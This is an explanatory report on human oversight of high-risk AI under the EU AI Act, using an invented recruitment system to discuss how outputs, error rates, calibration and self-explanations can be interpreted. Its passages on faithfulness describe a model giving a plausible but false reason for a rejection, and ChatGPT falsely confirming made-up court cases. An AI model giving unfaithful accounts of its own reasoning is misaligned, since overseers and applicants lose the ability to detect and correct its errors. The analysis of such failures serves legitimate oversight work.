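# What human oversight of high-risk AI requires: understanding outputs and trusting a model's explanation of itself

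## The legal duty to oversee high-risk AI

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classifies AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and places light duties or none on most others. One requirement for high-risk systems is human oversight, which means that a person must be able to monitor the system while it is in use, interpret its output and disregard that output. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, one reason for such rules is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated someone, such as a job applicant, unfairly.

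In a hypothetical hiring case, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from suitable people. A system built on a language model reads each application and recommends interview or rejection to a recruiter, who decides. For one applicant, she sees "reject" above a fluent paragraph of reasons. What must she be able to do at that point?

The paragraph of reasons is a self-explanation, a statement the model generates about why it gave an output. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose the paragraph gives "little experience with budgets" as the reason, but a two-year gap in the CV determined the output. The recruiter then has a plausible but unfaithful self-explanation, and she cannot tell from her screen that it is unfaithful. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output automatically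 or too much.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who is responsible

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices, toys and lifts are examples. Under Article 6(2), it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, includes recruitment, workforce management, creditworthiness, education, biometrics, law enforcement and migration among these uses. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an employment example, so the hiring system is on the list by default.

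Under Article 6(3), as Legal 500 summarises it, a provider may conclude that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it only carries out a narrow procedural step or preparatory work. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. This exception never covers profiling. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A system that reads a CV and returns "reject" fits that definition on almost any interpretation.

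The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, provisionally prevent employers from avoiding the high-risk class simply by having a recruiter decide while the system advises. On Legal 500's reading of the draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of that class, because the law requires oversight of high-risk systems but does not use it to decide which systems are high-risk. A second Legal 500 briefing, *AI In HR* (2026), applies the draft to personnel work and names CV review and candidate ranking as typical cases. There, classification depends on the system's actual influence on the employment decision. The rule also seems logical, because under the opposite rule a provider could escape the duty to make oversight possible by pointing to an overseer, however little she was able to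 do.

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* (AI Act Service Desk) defines a provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is the body that uses the system under its authority. The July 2026 amendments changed neither definition, as the comparison of old and new text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider or deployer based outside the Union comes under the Act if someone uses the system's output in the Union.

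In the simplest hiring case, a software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but the roles can easily be divided differently. "Putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so an employer that commissions a screening tool built on a general-purpose language model, and runs it under its own name, is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties. An employer that hands the whole search to a recruitment agency may be neither. The Commission's guidelines on the transparency duties of Article 50, a different part of the Act, are of some help here. As Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports them, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A company that merely commissions an advertising agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer.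 By analogy, an employer that leaves the choice of tools to its recruitment agency would not be a deployer either, while an employer that tells the agency which tool to use, and with what settings, probably would be.

Article 3 defines neither "human oversight" nor a role for the person who carries it out. Article 14 refers only to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns oversight. "Overseer" is a convenient name for such a person. In the hiring case, the recruiter both oversees the system and decides on the applicant, but an employer could give the two jobs to different people.

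"Output" also has no definition of its own, but the definition of an AI system gives examples: predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. "Reject" is a recommendation. The model's explanation under it is generated content, so on the plain wording it is an output too. If the recruiter must interpret the output correctly, she must therefore interpret the explanation correctly as well.

### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

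The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the amendments. The article's first four paragraphs start with a general aim and end with a list of abilities.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system, with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Even thorough testing before launch does not satisfy this requirement.

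Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. In hiring, the obvious right at stake is non-discrimination. The paragraph covers both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. If the instructions require the recruiter to read each application and she confirms rejections in batches without opening them, that seems to be such misuse, and it is certainly foreseeable.

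Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A provider may rely on one or both of two types. The provider builds the first type into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows the application next to the recommendation. The deployer carries out the second type, such as having a second recruiter read a sample of the rejections, but the provider must identify these measures before the system goes on the market. An employer that receives a hiring system with no oversight measures in its instructions therefore has reason to ask the seller for them before designing its own.

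Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | In the invented hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | She knows that the system reads foreign diplomas badly, and notices when it suddenly rejects nearly everyone |
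| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that after three hundred recommendations she may agree out of habit |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available | She can tell what "reject" does and does not establish about this applicant |
| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites an applicant whom the system would reject |
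| (e) | Intervene in the operation or halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure | She stops the run, and the remaining applications stay pending |

Point (b) specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions people take, and the hiring system is one of these. But it calls only for the overseer to remain aware of a tendency, and a recruiter can know that she tends to follow the system's recommendations and still follow them. Anyone arguing that the law demands more than awareness has to rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

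Point (d) is the easiest for a provider to demonstrate, because an inspector can check that an override button exists, but its value depends on point (c). Suppose, still in the invented case, that the system recommends 800 rejections and that 40 of those applicants, or one in twenty, are suitable. A recruiter who cannot tell which 40 they are can only override rejections at random or leave them all in place. Most of the practical difficulty of oversight lies in determining what it takes to interpret an output "correctly", which is disputed. Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools and methods available" but does not specify whether a model's explanation of itself qualifies, and a provider may well present the paragraph of reasons as such a tool.

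Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems. Under paragraph 5, a deployer of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Hiring has no such rule, so one recruiter may be enough if the arrangement as a whole is proportionate to the risk.

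### Article 26(2): whom the deployer must put there

Article 14 covers what the system must let overseers do. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. Competence presumably means that the recruiter can judge an application for this job without the system, since otherwise she has nothing to compare its recommendation with. Training would cover this system and the ways it fails. Authority means that she can reverse a rejection, and have the reversal stand, without the consent of a manager whose targets depend on speed. Support is the vaguest of the four terms, and its natural reading includes time. At five minutes each, 1,000 applications take a little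 over 83 hours, or about two full working weeks. At thirty seconds each, they take just over eight hours. An employer that budgets one day for the job has in effect limited her to about thirty seconds per application, whatever its oversight policy says.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to decide how to organise its resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicated. The deployer must still follow the instructions for use (Article 26(1)) and monitor the system's operation (Article 26(5)). If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority (Article 26(5)). It must also keep the system's automatic logs.

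The legislator recently weakened the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4, which is separate from the duty in Article 26(2). Since July 2026, Article 4 has only required providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, and they do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Some advice to employers, including Legal 500's personnel briefing, still describes a duty to ensure adequate literacy, which is now too strict for ordinary staff. Employers cannot rely on Article 4 for overseers of high-risk systems, however, because Article 26(2) makes the necessary competence a condition of assigning the task.

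Together, the two articles require the provider to deliver a system that a person can oversee, and the deployer to find and equip that person. Either can fail while the other complies. A well-trained recruiter with plenty of time cannot do much with a system that shows her only "reject" and a paragraph she cannot check, and a good interface is of little use to someone with thirty seconds per applicant. Neither article places a duty on the recruiter. If she approves a wrong rejection, the questions under the AI Act go to the company that built the system and the employer that assigned her to oversee it.

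### When the duties apply, and what guidance exists

These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later, but the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the hiring system, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through Annex I. According to the recitals, the reasons were that technical standards and other guidance arrived late and that setting up national authorities took longer than planned. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, and advises companies not to plan for a further extension. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*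 describes the core requirements as unchanged.

If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this rule by type and model, so if the provider lawfully sold one unit before December 2027, later units of the same unchanged type are exempt too. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided that the type was on the market in time and its design has not changed. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It is doubtful how far the exemption helps with language models, because providers often replace the underlying model. The amended article does not settle whether such a replacement is a significant change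 in design, though presumably it sometimes is.

The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group of companies develops both. Deployers outside the group remain under national supervision. If the maker of a large language model sold the hiring system itself, the AI Office could therefore examine the provider's side of the oversight while a national authority examined the employer's.

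Official guidance is limited. The Commission published draft classification guidelines in May 2026, more than three months after their due date of 2 February. The consultation closed in July, and by 20 November 2026 the Commission had still not adopted a final version, according to Legal 500. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a weaker source because it is a software vendor's blog, reports that the Commission plans to do so by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) reserves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the Court of Justice of the EU. A company that departs from the guidelines would still be wise to record why.

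Those guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. When the draft appeared, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted that guidance on the obligations would follow separately. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, including both oversight provisions, but the relevant point sets no deadline. There was no sign of them by the beginning of December 2026, although the Commission had completed its guidelines on transparency under Article 50 in November.

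Harmonised standards could have filled the gap, because the Act presumes that a system which conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. For now, a provider has very little beyond the wording of Article 14 to help it judge whether its screen lets a recruiter "correctly interpret" a rejection.

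### Comparable duties outside the EU

Other countries have similar duties with different triggers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in recruitment, to arrange for human management and supervision. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and since February 2026 a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a recruiter is meaningfully involved, the special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, which is nearly the reverse of the effect of the Commission's draft. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private employers. It sorts systems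 into four impact levels and requires a human to make the final decision at the upper two.

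## What correctly interpreting an output requires

Under Article 14(4)(c), an overseer must be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Read narrowly, this requires her to know what the output means, how reliable it is and where it fails. Read widely, it also requires her to know why the system gave this particular output.

In the invented hiring case, the recruiter sees "reject" next to an applicant's name. On the narrow reading, she can interpret this recommendation if she knows that it predicts how experienced recruiters would judge the application, that about one rejection in 18 is wrong, and that the system handles foreign diplomas poorly. On the wide reading, she also needs to know that the two-year gap in this applicant's CV determined the recommendation. A provider can supply what the narrow reading requires by testing the system, whatever model it uses. Supplying the true reason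 for each output is much harder, particularly with a large language model.

### The wording of Article 14

The wording slightly favours the narrow reading. Point (c) requires interpreting the output and does not mention the model or its reasoning. A nurse who knows a thermometer's scale, its usual error and that a hot drink distorts the result can correctly interpret a reading of 39 degrees without knowing how the sensor produced it. Point (c) also mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those "available", which would be a strange way to require a tool that explains each output.

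Supporters of the wide reading can answer that a thermometer measures one thing, while a hiring recommendation combines many considerations, some of which may be irrelevant or unlawful. They can add that point (a) already requires the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limitations, so point (c) would seem to repeat it if it covered only reliability and known failures. But the two points would overlap less than this suggests, because point (a) concerns the system in general and point (c) concerns its output. A recruiter may know that the system handles foreign diplomas badly and still fail to notice that the application she is reviewing includes one.

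*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), finds no clear consensus among researchers on what "interpretability" means, so technical usage does not settle what correctly interpreting an output requires. The paper cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definition includes both why a system made a decision and what the decision means in its context.

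### What Article 13 adds

Article 13(1) requires providers to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Because the transparency only has to be sufficient for that purpose, a provider does not have to disclose everything about the model.

Paragraph 3 lists what the instructions for use must contain. The text, which AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, reproduces in its transparency guide, treats the items differently. The provider must always state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy with its metrics, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which use may create risks. Four other items carry the words "where applicable" or "when appropriate":

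- the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output (point (b)(iv));
- its performance for specific persons or groups (point (b)(v));
- specifications for the input data, and other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data (point (b)(vi));
- information that enables deployers to interpret the output (point (b)(vii)).

The qualifier "where applicable" in point (b)(iv) fits the narrow reading. If every high-risk system had to explain each of its outputs, the capability to do so would always be applicable and the qualifier would be pointless. The natural meaning is that a provider must describe this capability if its system has it. A supporter of the wide reading could reply that "where applicable" means "where the overseer needs it", which is possible but less natural.

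Those two words also appear in point (b)(vii), which covers interpretation, but paragraph 1 requires interpretability without any such qualifier. A provider therefore cannot declare interpretation "not applicable" and give the recruiter only a "reject".

Paragraph 3(d) then requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Annex IV, on technical documentation, also requires the provider to assess which technical measures are needed to interpret outputs (point 2(e), reproduced in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). A provider that thinks recruiters using its system need no explanations can therefore argue this, but must do so in writing.

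Recital 72 falls between the two readings. As Schnurr quotes it, the aim is for deployers to understand how the system works, evaluate its functionality and know its strengths and limitations. Understanding how the system works takes more than a list of error rates, but it still concerns the system as a whole, and the quoted passage does not mention the reasons for an individual output.

### Whether overriding an output takes reasons

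The purpose of oversight supports the wide reading more than the wording does. A recruiter who knows only that one rejection in 18 is wrong cannot tell whether this one is. If she knew that the CV gap had determined it, she could decide that the gap is irrelevant to the job and invite the applicant. If the gap was parental leave, she might also notice that rejecting the applicant because of it could be illegal discrimination, which she could not tell from the word "reject" alone.

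This argument assumes that she receives the true reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more damage than none, because it may lead her to confirm a rejection she would otherwise have questioned. Schnurr reports studies in which people adapted their decisions to the explanations they saw, both in the case explained and in later ones.

The argument also omits other information about the individual case that could help her. She can read the application herself. The screen can flag a foreign diploma or show that the applicant's score was just below the cutoff. Schnurr suggests that communicating how uncertain the system is about a specific output may sometimes support oversight better than explaining the output. Discrimination is often easier to detect by comparing error rates between groups than by reading explanations one at a time. To override an output, she needs more than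 averages over 1,000 applicants, but she does not always need the system's reasons for that output.

### Who holds which view

Schnurr concludes that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy the requirements on interpretation. In his view, the Act requires models that people can understand directly, or explanations added afterwards, only where nothing else can control a specific risk. Confusingly, he uses "interpretability in the narrow sense" to mean understanding why a system gave an output, which is what the wide reading adds in this report. He cites Panigutti and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the Act does not mandate explainable-AI methods and relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. However, they analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, so they support his view of the final text only indirectly. CERRE's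 project also had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. None of these contributors is responsible for the paper, but its conclusion is convenient for companies that sell AI systems.

Punzi and colleagues come closer to the wide reading. Their paper, with co-authors at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. Under Article 14(4)(c), they ask which interpretability tools the provider supplies. They explain that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a score in order to detect errors or biased reasoning and override the recommendation. In this explanation, they argue from purpose and do not address the words "where applicable" or "available". A compliance team may also have good reasons to ask for more than the legal minimum.

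The same paper shows why the wide reading would be hard to satisfy in hiring. Many providers build on another company's language model. That company is only required to give them fairly general documentation, while the more detailed technical file goes to the AI Office and national authorities. Such a provider can measure how often its hiring system is wrong, but may have no access to the inner workings that led to a particular "reject".

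Schnurr mentions two researchers who want to go further than either reading. Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models, and Alex London argues that in medicine accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain. These are claims about which models people should use, so they don't establish what Article 14 requires.

On balance, the narrow reading better describes the minimum for every high-risk system, provided that the overseer can apply it to the individual output. She also needs the reasons for an output when she has no other way to find the errors that matter. The Court of Justice may disagree, but the duty does not yet apply, so a ruling is probably years away.

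### The Spanish guides and the draft standard

Spain's supervisor, AESIA, recommends more than this minimum in its guides, which came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and authorities try out the Act's requirements together. The guides are not binding, and the versions of 10 December 2025 predate the Digital Omnibus.

In its transparency guide, AESIA defines a transparent system as one that everyone who creates or interacts with it can fully understand, which is a much higher standard than "sufficiently transparent". AESIA interprets Article 13(3)(b)(iv) to mean that the instructions should, "if required", detail the features and parameters the system uses, so that deployers can evaluate the model's internal logic.

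AESIA (2025) has a separate guide to human oversight, which interprets Article 14(4)(c) as a duty to ensure that interpretation methods and tools exist. The Act itself refers only to those available. The guide recommends three measures in particular:

- Give detail at every level, from the system's general criteria, through its treatment of similar cases, to the single decision.
- Adapt the language to the person who reads it.
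- Use counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the output to change.

In the hiring case, the middle level of detail would let the recruiter call up ten applicants with similar experience and check whether the system treated them alike. An odd result would be a reason to look again, even without an explanation. Counterfactuals belong to the wide reading, since "with no gap in the CV, the recommendation would have been interview" is a statement about why the system made its recommendation. The value of such a statement depends on whether someone has run the altered application through the system.

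AESIA also advises providers to choose the simplest model that meets the business objective, and says they may have to discard "black box" models in high-risk uses. In its examples, a system for granting family aid and an insulin pump, it chooses decision trees and linear regressions and rules out neural networks. Applied strictly, this advice would exclude the language model in the hiring case. The Act does not exclude such models, and AESIA says in the guide that its examples are not general solutions. But a provider that chooses a language model for hiring should expect a Spanish inspector to ask what the extra complexity achieves.

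A European standard on human oversight is also being drafted. DIN, the German standards institute, published the German edition of draft prEN 18229-3, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. DIN sells the draft and publishes only the table of contents. Clause 5.6 covers the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, with one part on support for the "designated persons" and one on their training material. It is short, since it starts on page 21 and the next clause starts on page 22. Other clauses cover automation bias, the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and the instructions for use. The headings do not show which reading the drafters chose.

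### What the error rates mean for one applicant

Under both readings, the overseer must know how reliable an output is, so a provider can start by testing that. Suppose the provider of the invented hiring system tests it on 1,000 past applications, 200 of them from suitable people. The results replace the rounder figure of 800 rejections used earlier.

| | System recommends interview | System recommends rejection | Total |
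|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other applicants | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 160 suitable applicants and 680 unsuitable ones, so its accuracy is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. That is only four percentage points better than a system that rejects everybody, which would reach 80% by being right about all 800 unsuitable applicants but would find none of the suitable ones.

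The recruiter needs other figures because she deals with one recommendation at a time. When she sees "interview", the applicant has a 57% chance of being suitable (160 out of 280). That is not much better than a coin toss, but far better than the 20% she would get by picking at random. When she sees "reject", the recommendation has a 5.6% chance of being wrong (40 out of 720, or one in 18). If she read all 720 rejected applications at five minutes each, she would need 60 hours and would find a wrong rejection every hour and a half on average.

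A suitable applicant is interested instead in her risk of being wrongly rejected, which is one in five because the system rejects 40 of the 200 suitable people. The same 40 people make up only one in 18 of all rejections, so a provider that publishes only that figure makes the system look rather better than it is.

The figures also change with the pool of applicants. Suppose that the system continues to recommend interviews for 80% of suitable applicants and 15% of the others, as in the test. For every 1,000 applications, the recruiter would then face these rates:

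| Suitable applicants in the pool | Interview recommendations that are right | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 39 |
| 200 | 57% | 1 in 18 |
| 500 | 84% | About 1 in 5 |

So an employer with an unusually strong pool cannot rely on the "one in 18" figure, even if the system works exactly as it did in the provider's test. The employer may wrongly reject 100 people when the instructions led it to expect 40.

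### Writing an interpretation specification

An interpretation specification is a short document that the overseer uses to work out what an output means and when to ignore it. The Act does not use the term, but most of the contents belong in the instructions for use under Article 13(3). Schnurr recommends basing those instructions on model cards, a common format for documenting a model's uses, test results and limits, and extending them to cover the whole system. The core of the specification for the invented hiring system could fit on one page.

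| Question | Entry in the invented hiring case | Main basis in Article 13(3) |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system predict? | Whether two experienced recruiters, reading the application without the system, would both call the applicant suitable for this post. It does not predict performance in the job. | (b)(i), (vii) |
| For whom? | Applicants for office jobs who send a CV in English or Spanish | (b)(i), (v) |
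| With what error rates? | 43% of interview recommendations and 1 rejection in 18 are wrong; the system rejects 1 suitable applicant in 5. Test pool: 20% suitable. | (b)(ii) |
| At what threshold? | "Interview" from a score of 60 out of 100 | (b)(vii) |
| When is the output void? | Foreign diplomas, scanned CVs, other languages, other types of job, any change of model or prompt | (b)(ii), (iii), (vi) |

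**What the system predicts.** This entry is hard to write for a hiring system. Schnurr uses hiring as his example of a field without a clear "ground truth", because people disagree about what makes a candidate the right choice, and from whose point of view. The 200 "suitable" applicants in the test are people someone labelled suitable. If that label comes from the employer's past decisions, an error rate of one in 18 measures how often the system disagrees with past recruiters, whose decisions may reflect prejudice. The employer also never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask providers to say who labelled the applicants, whether they were recruiters, and what instructions they had.

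Correct interpretation also depends on the type of system. Some hiring tools rank applicants and shortlist the best. If the tool always recommends the top 280, "reject" means only that at least 280 others scored higher. A recruiter who takes it to mean "unsuitable" misinterprets it, even if the ranking is accurate.

Averages can hide a group for which the system works badly. Suppose that 60 of the 720 rejected applicants have foreign diplomas and that 12 of them are suitable. One rejection in five is then wrong for this group. Of the other 660, 28 are suitable, so about one rejection in 24 is wrong. A recruiter who knows only the correct overall rate of one in 18 would underestimate the error rate for the first group and overestimate it for the second. This is why the performance figures for specific groups in Article 13(3)(b)(v) matter so much in hiring, even though the provider only has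 to give them "when appropriate".

The specification should give the number of cases behind each error rate. With 40 errors in 720 rejections, the true rate could plausibly be from about one in 25 to one in 13. With 12 errors in 60, the range is much wider. A language model may also give different recommendations for the same application on different runs, so the provider should repeat the test and report how often the recommendation changes.

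**The threshold** is how strong an application must be before the system recommends an interview, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose the provider lowers it, and the system now recommends 180 of the 200 suitable applicants and 240 of the others. Accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, and only 43% of interview recommendations are right. But the system now rejects 20 suitable people instead of 40. An employer short of candidates might well prefer this setting, and could not make the choice from the accuracy figure alone.

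Some language-model systems have no visible threshold because the model just writes "interview" or "reject". The threshold then depends partly on the prompt, the provider's standing instruction to the model. "Recommend only outstanding applicants" and "reject only clearly unsuitable applicants" will probably produce different results, so the provider has to record the prompt and retest the system when the prompt changes.

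The specification is void outside the conditions of the test, because nobody knows the error rates there. The recruiter should then ignore the recommendation and judge the application herself. She will not remember a long list of exceptions after three hundred applications, so the system should detect as many as it can and withhold the recommendation in those cases. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether real inputs stay within the formats, sources and statistical properties they tested, and how they handle changes made by an outside model supplier. In the hiring case, such a change voids the specification even if the recruiter's screen looks the same.

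### Confidence figures and calibration

Error rates describe groups of outputs. A confidence figure for each output could help the recruiter decide which rejections to read first, if it is calibrated. This means that at every confidence level, the figure matches how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten outputs marked 90% are correct.

Suppose the hiring system gives 99% confidence for 500 of its 720 rejections and 84% for the other 220. In the test, 5 of the 500 and 35 of the 220 turn out to be wrong, so both figures are calibrated. The recruiter can find up to 35 of the 40 wrong rejections by reading only the 220 less certain ones. That would take a little over 18 hours, compared with 60 for all 720. She still does not know why the system rejected anyone, but she is much better able to override it.

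Calibration alone is not enough for this. If the system marked all 720 rejections "94%", the figure would be calibrated, since about 94% of them (680) are correct, but it would not help her choose among them. It would also be too high for applicants with foreign diplomas, since only 80% of their rejections are correct. A provider should therefore also check calibration within relevant groups, and repeat the check if the employer's applicant pool differs much from the test pool.

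A language model can write "I am 95% confident" under a recommendation. It generates that number as text, like the rest of the paragraph, and nothing in this process guarantees that recommendations marked this way are right 95% of the time. Only a comparison with cases where the right answer is known can show whether they are. A provider can also derive a confidence figure from the probabilities the model assigns to "interview" and "reject", or from how often repeated runs agree. Those figures need the same check, because a model can repeat a mistake consistently.

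To check the model's stated confidence, the provider runs the system on labelled applications that it did not use to set the prompt or the threshold. It groups the recommendations by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. If the model marks 200 rejections "95%" and 150 of them are right, the recruiter's screen should show 75%. The groups must be reasonably large, since 20 cases are too few to distinguish 95% from 85%. Punzi and colleagues ask providers, among other questions, below what confidence a result counts as unreliable, and why. A provider that has not compared stated confidence with actual accuracy cannot answer, and would do better to leave the number off the screen.

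## Choosing what the overseer is shown

Error rates and calibrated confidence figures help the recruiter in the invented hiring case choose which rejections to review. She then has to decide whether each one is right, and the provider can show her several kinds of information to help. Some of it lets her work out the answer herself, but she has to take the rest on trust.

### Understanding an output and trusting an explanation

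An overseer understands an output if she can predict what the system would do with a changed case, recognise a wrong output, and say what would have changed it. She trusts an explanation if she accepts it without other evidence. For example, a hiring system might reject an applicant because of a gap in her CV but give "little experience with budgets" as the reason. A recruiter who trusts that explanation will wrongly predict that the same applicant would get an interview if she had five years of budget experience. The system would still reject her because of the gap.

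In their technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) use "simulatability" to mean people's ability to work out the system's output by mentally applying the criteria they are given. Recognising a wrong output takes more than that. For example, a recruiter who can reproduce every result may still miss an error if she does not know the job.

The specification also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which gives enough information to choose that decision without implying anything about what affected it. The gap is the rationale for the rejection, while the lack of budget experience is at best a justification. Since ISO/IEC count both as the basis of an "explanation", a provider can truthfully advertise that its system explains its recommendations even if it gives only justifications.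 An employer should therefore ask which of the two the system provides.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. A system might highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

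### When it is reasonable to take a model's word

People believe most of what they know because someone told them, as the recruiter does whenever she believes a referee. This is reasonable if she knows the source is reliable about this kind of claim, or if she can check the claim and sometimes does.

The paragraph under "reject" claims that the applicant has little experience with budgets and that the system recommended rejection for that reason. The recruiter can check the applicant's experience against the CV in a minute, but nothing in the CV can confirm why the system recommended rejection. A recruiter who finds that the claim about the applicant is correct can easily go on to believe the claim about the system as well.

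To support the claim about the system, she would need evidence that its explanations are usually faithful. Its 84% accuracy is not that evidence, because the figure covers its recommendations, not its stated reasons. The evidence has to come from experiments on the system itself, not from reading hundreds of explanations. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

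Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyers could easily have checked this by searching the databases themselves.

### A model simple enough to read

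A points scorecard gives or deducts a few points for features of a case and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the provider in the invented case offered a scorecard that recommends an interview from 5 points:

| Feature of the application | Points |
|---|---|
| At least three years in a similar job | 3 |
| Required certificate | 2 |
| Responsibility for a budget | 1 |
| Gap of a year or more in the CV | −2 |

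The applicant has the experience, the certificate and the gap, but has never managed a budget. She scores 3 points and is rejected. The recruiter can see that budget experience would have raised her score only to 4, which is still a rejection, and that without the gap she would have scored 5 and got an interview.

The recruiter can also correct the total. If she learns that the gap was parental leave, she adds the 2 points back. Rudin (2018) stresses the importance of such corrections in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, because decision-makers often know something that is not in the data, and with an opaque score they cannot tell how far to adjust it. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that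 many judges do not know this.

A computer can find the points from past cases. The method Rudin describes considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each feature and looks for the combination with the lowest value of

$$\text{average prediction loss on past cases} + \lambda \times \text{number of features that carry points}$$

Here λ is the penalty for each extra line on the card. For a related kind of model, a list of if-then rules, she explains that λ = 0.01 means adding a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but recent algorithms can finish it within minutes for a moderate number of features. One scorecard they produced, for the risk of arrest within three years of release, has five lines worth plus or minus one point each. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73%.

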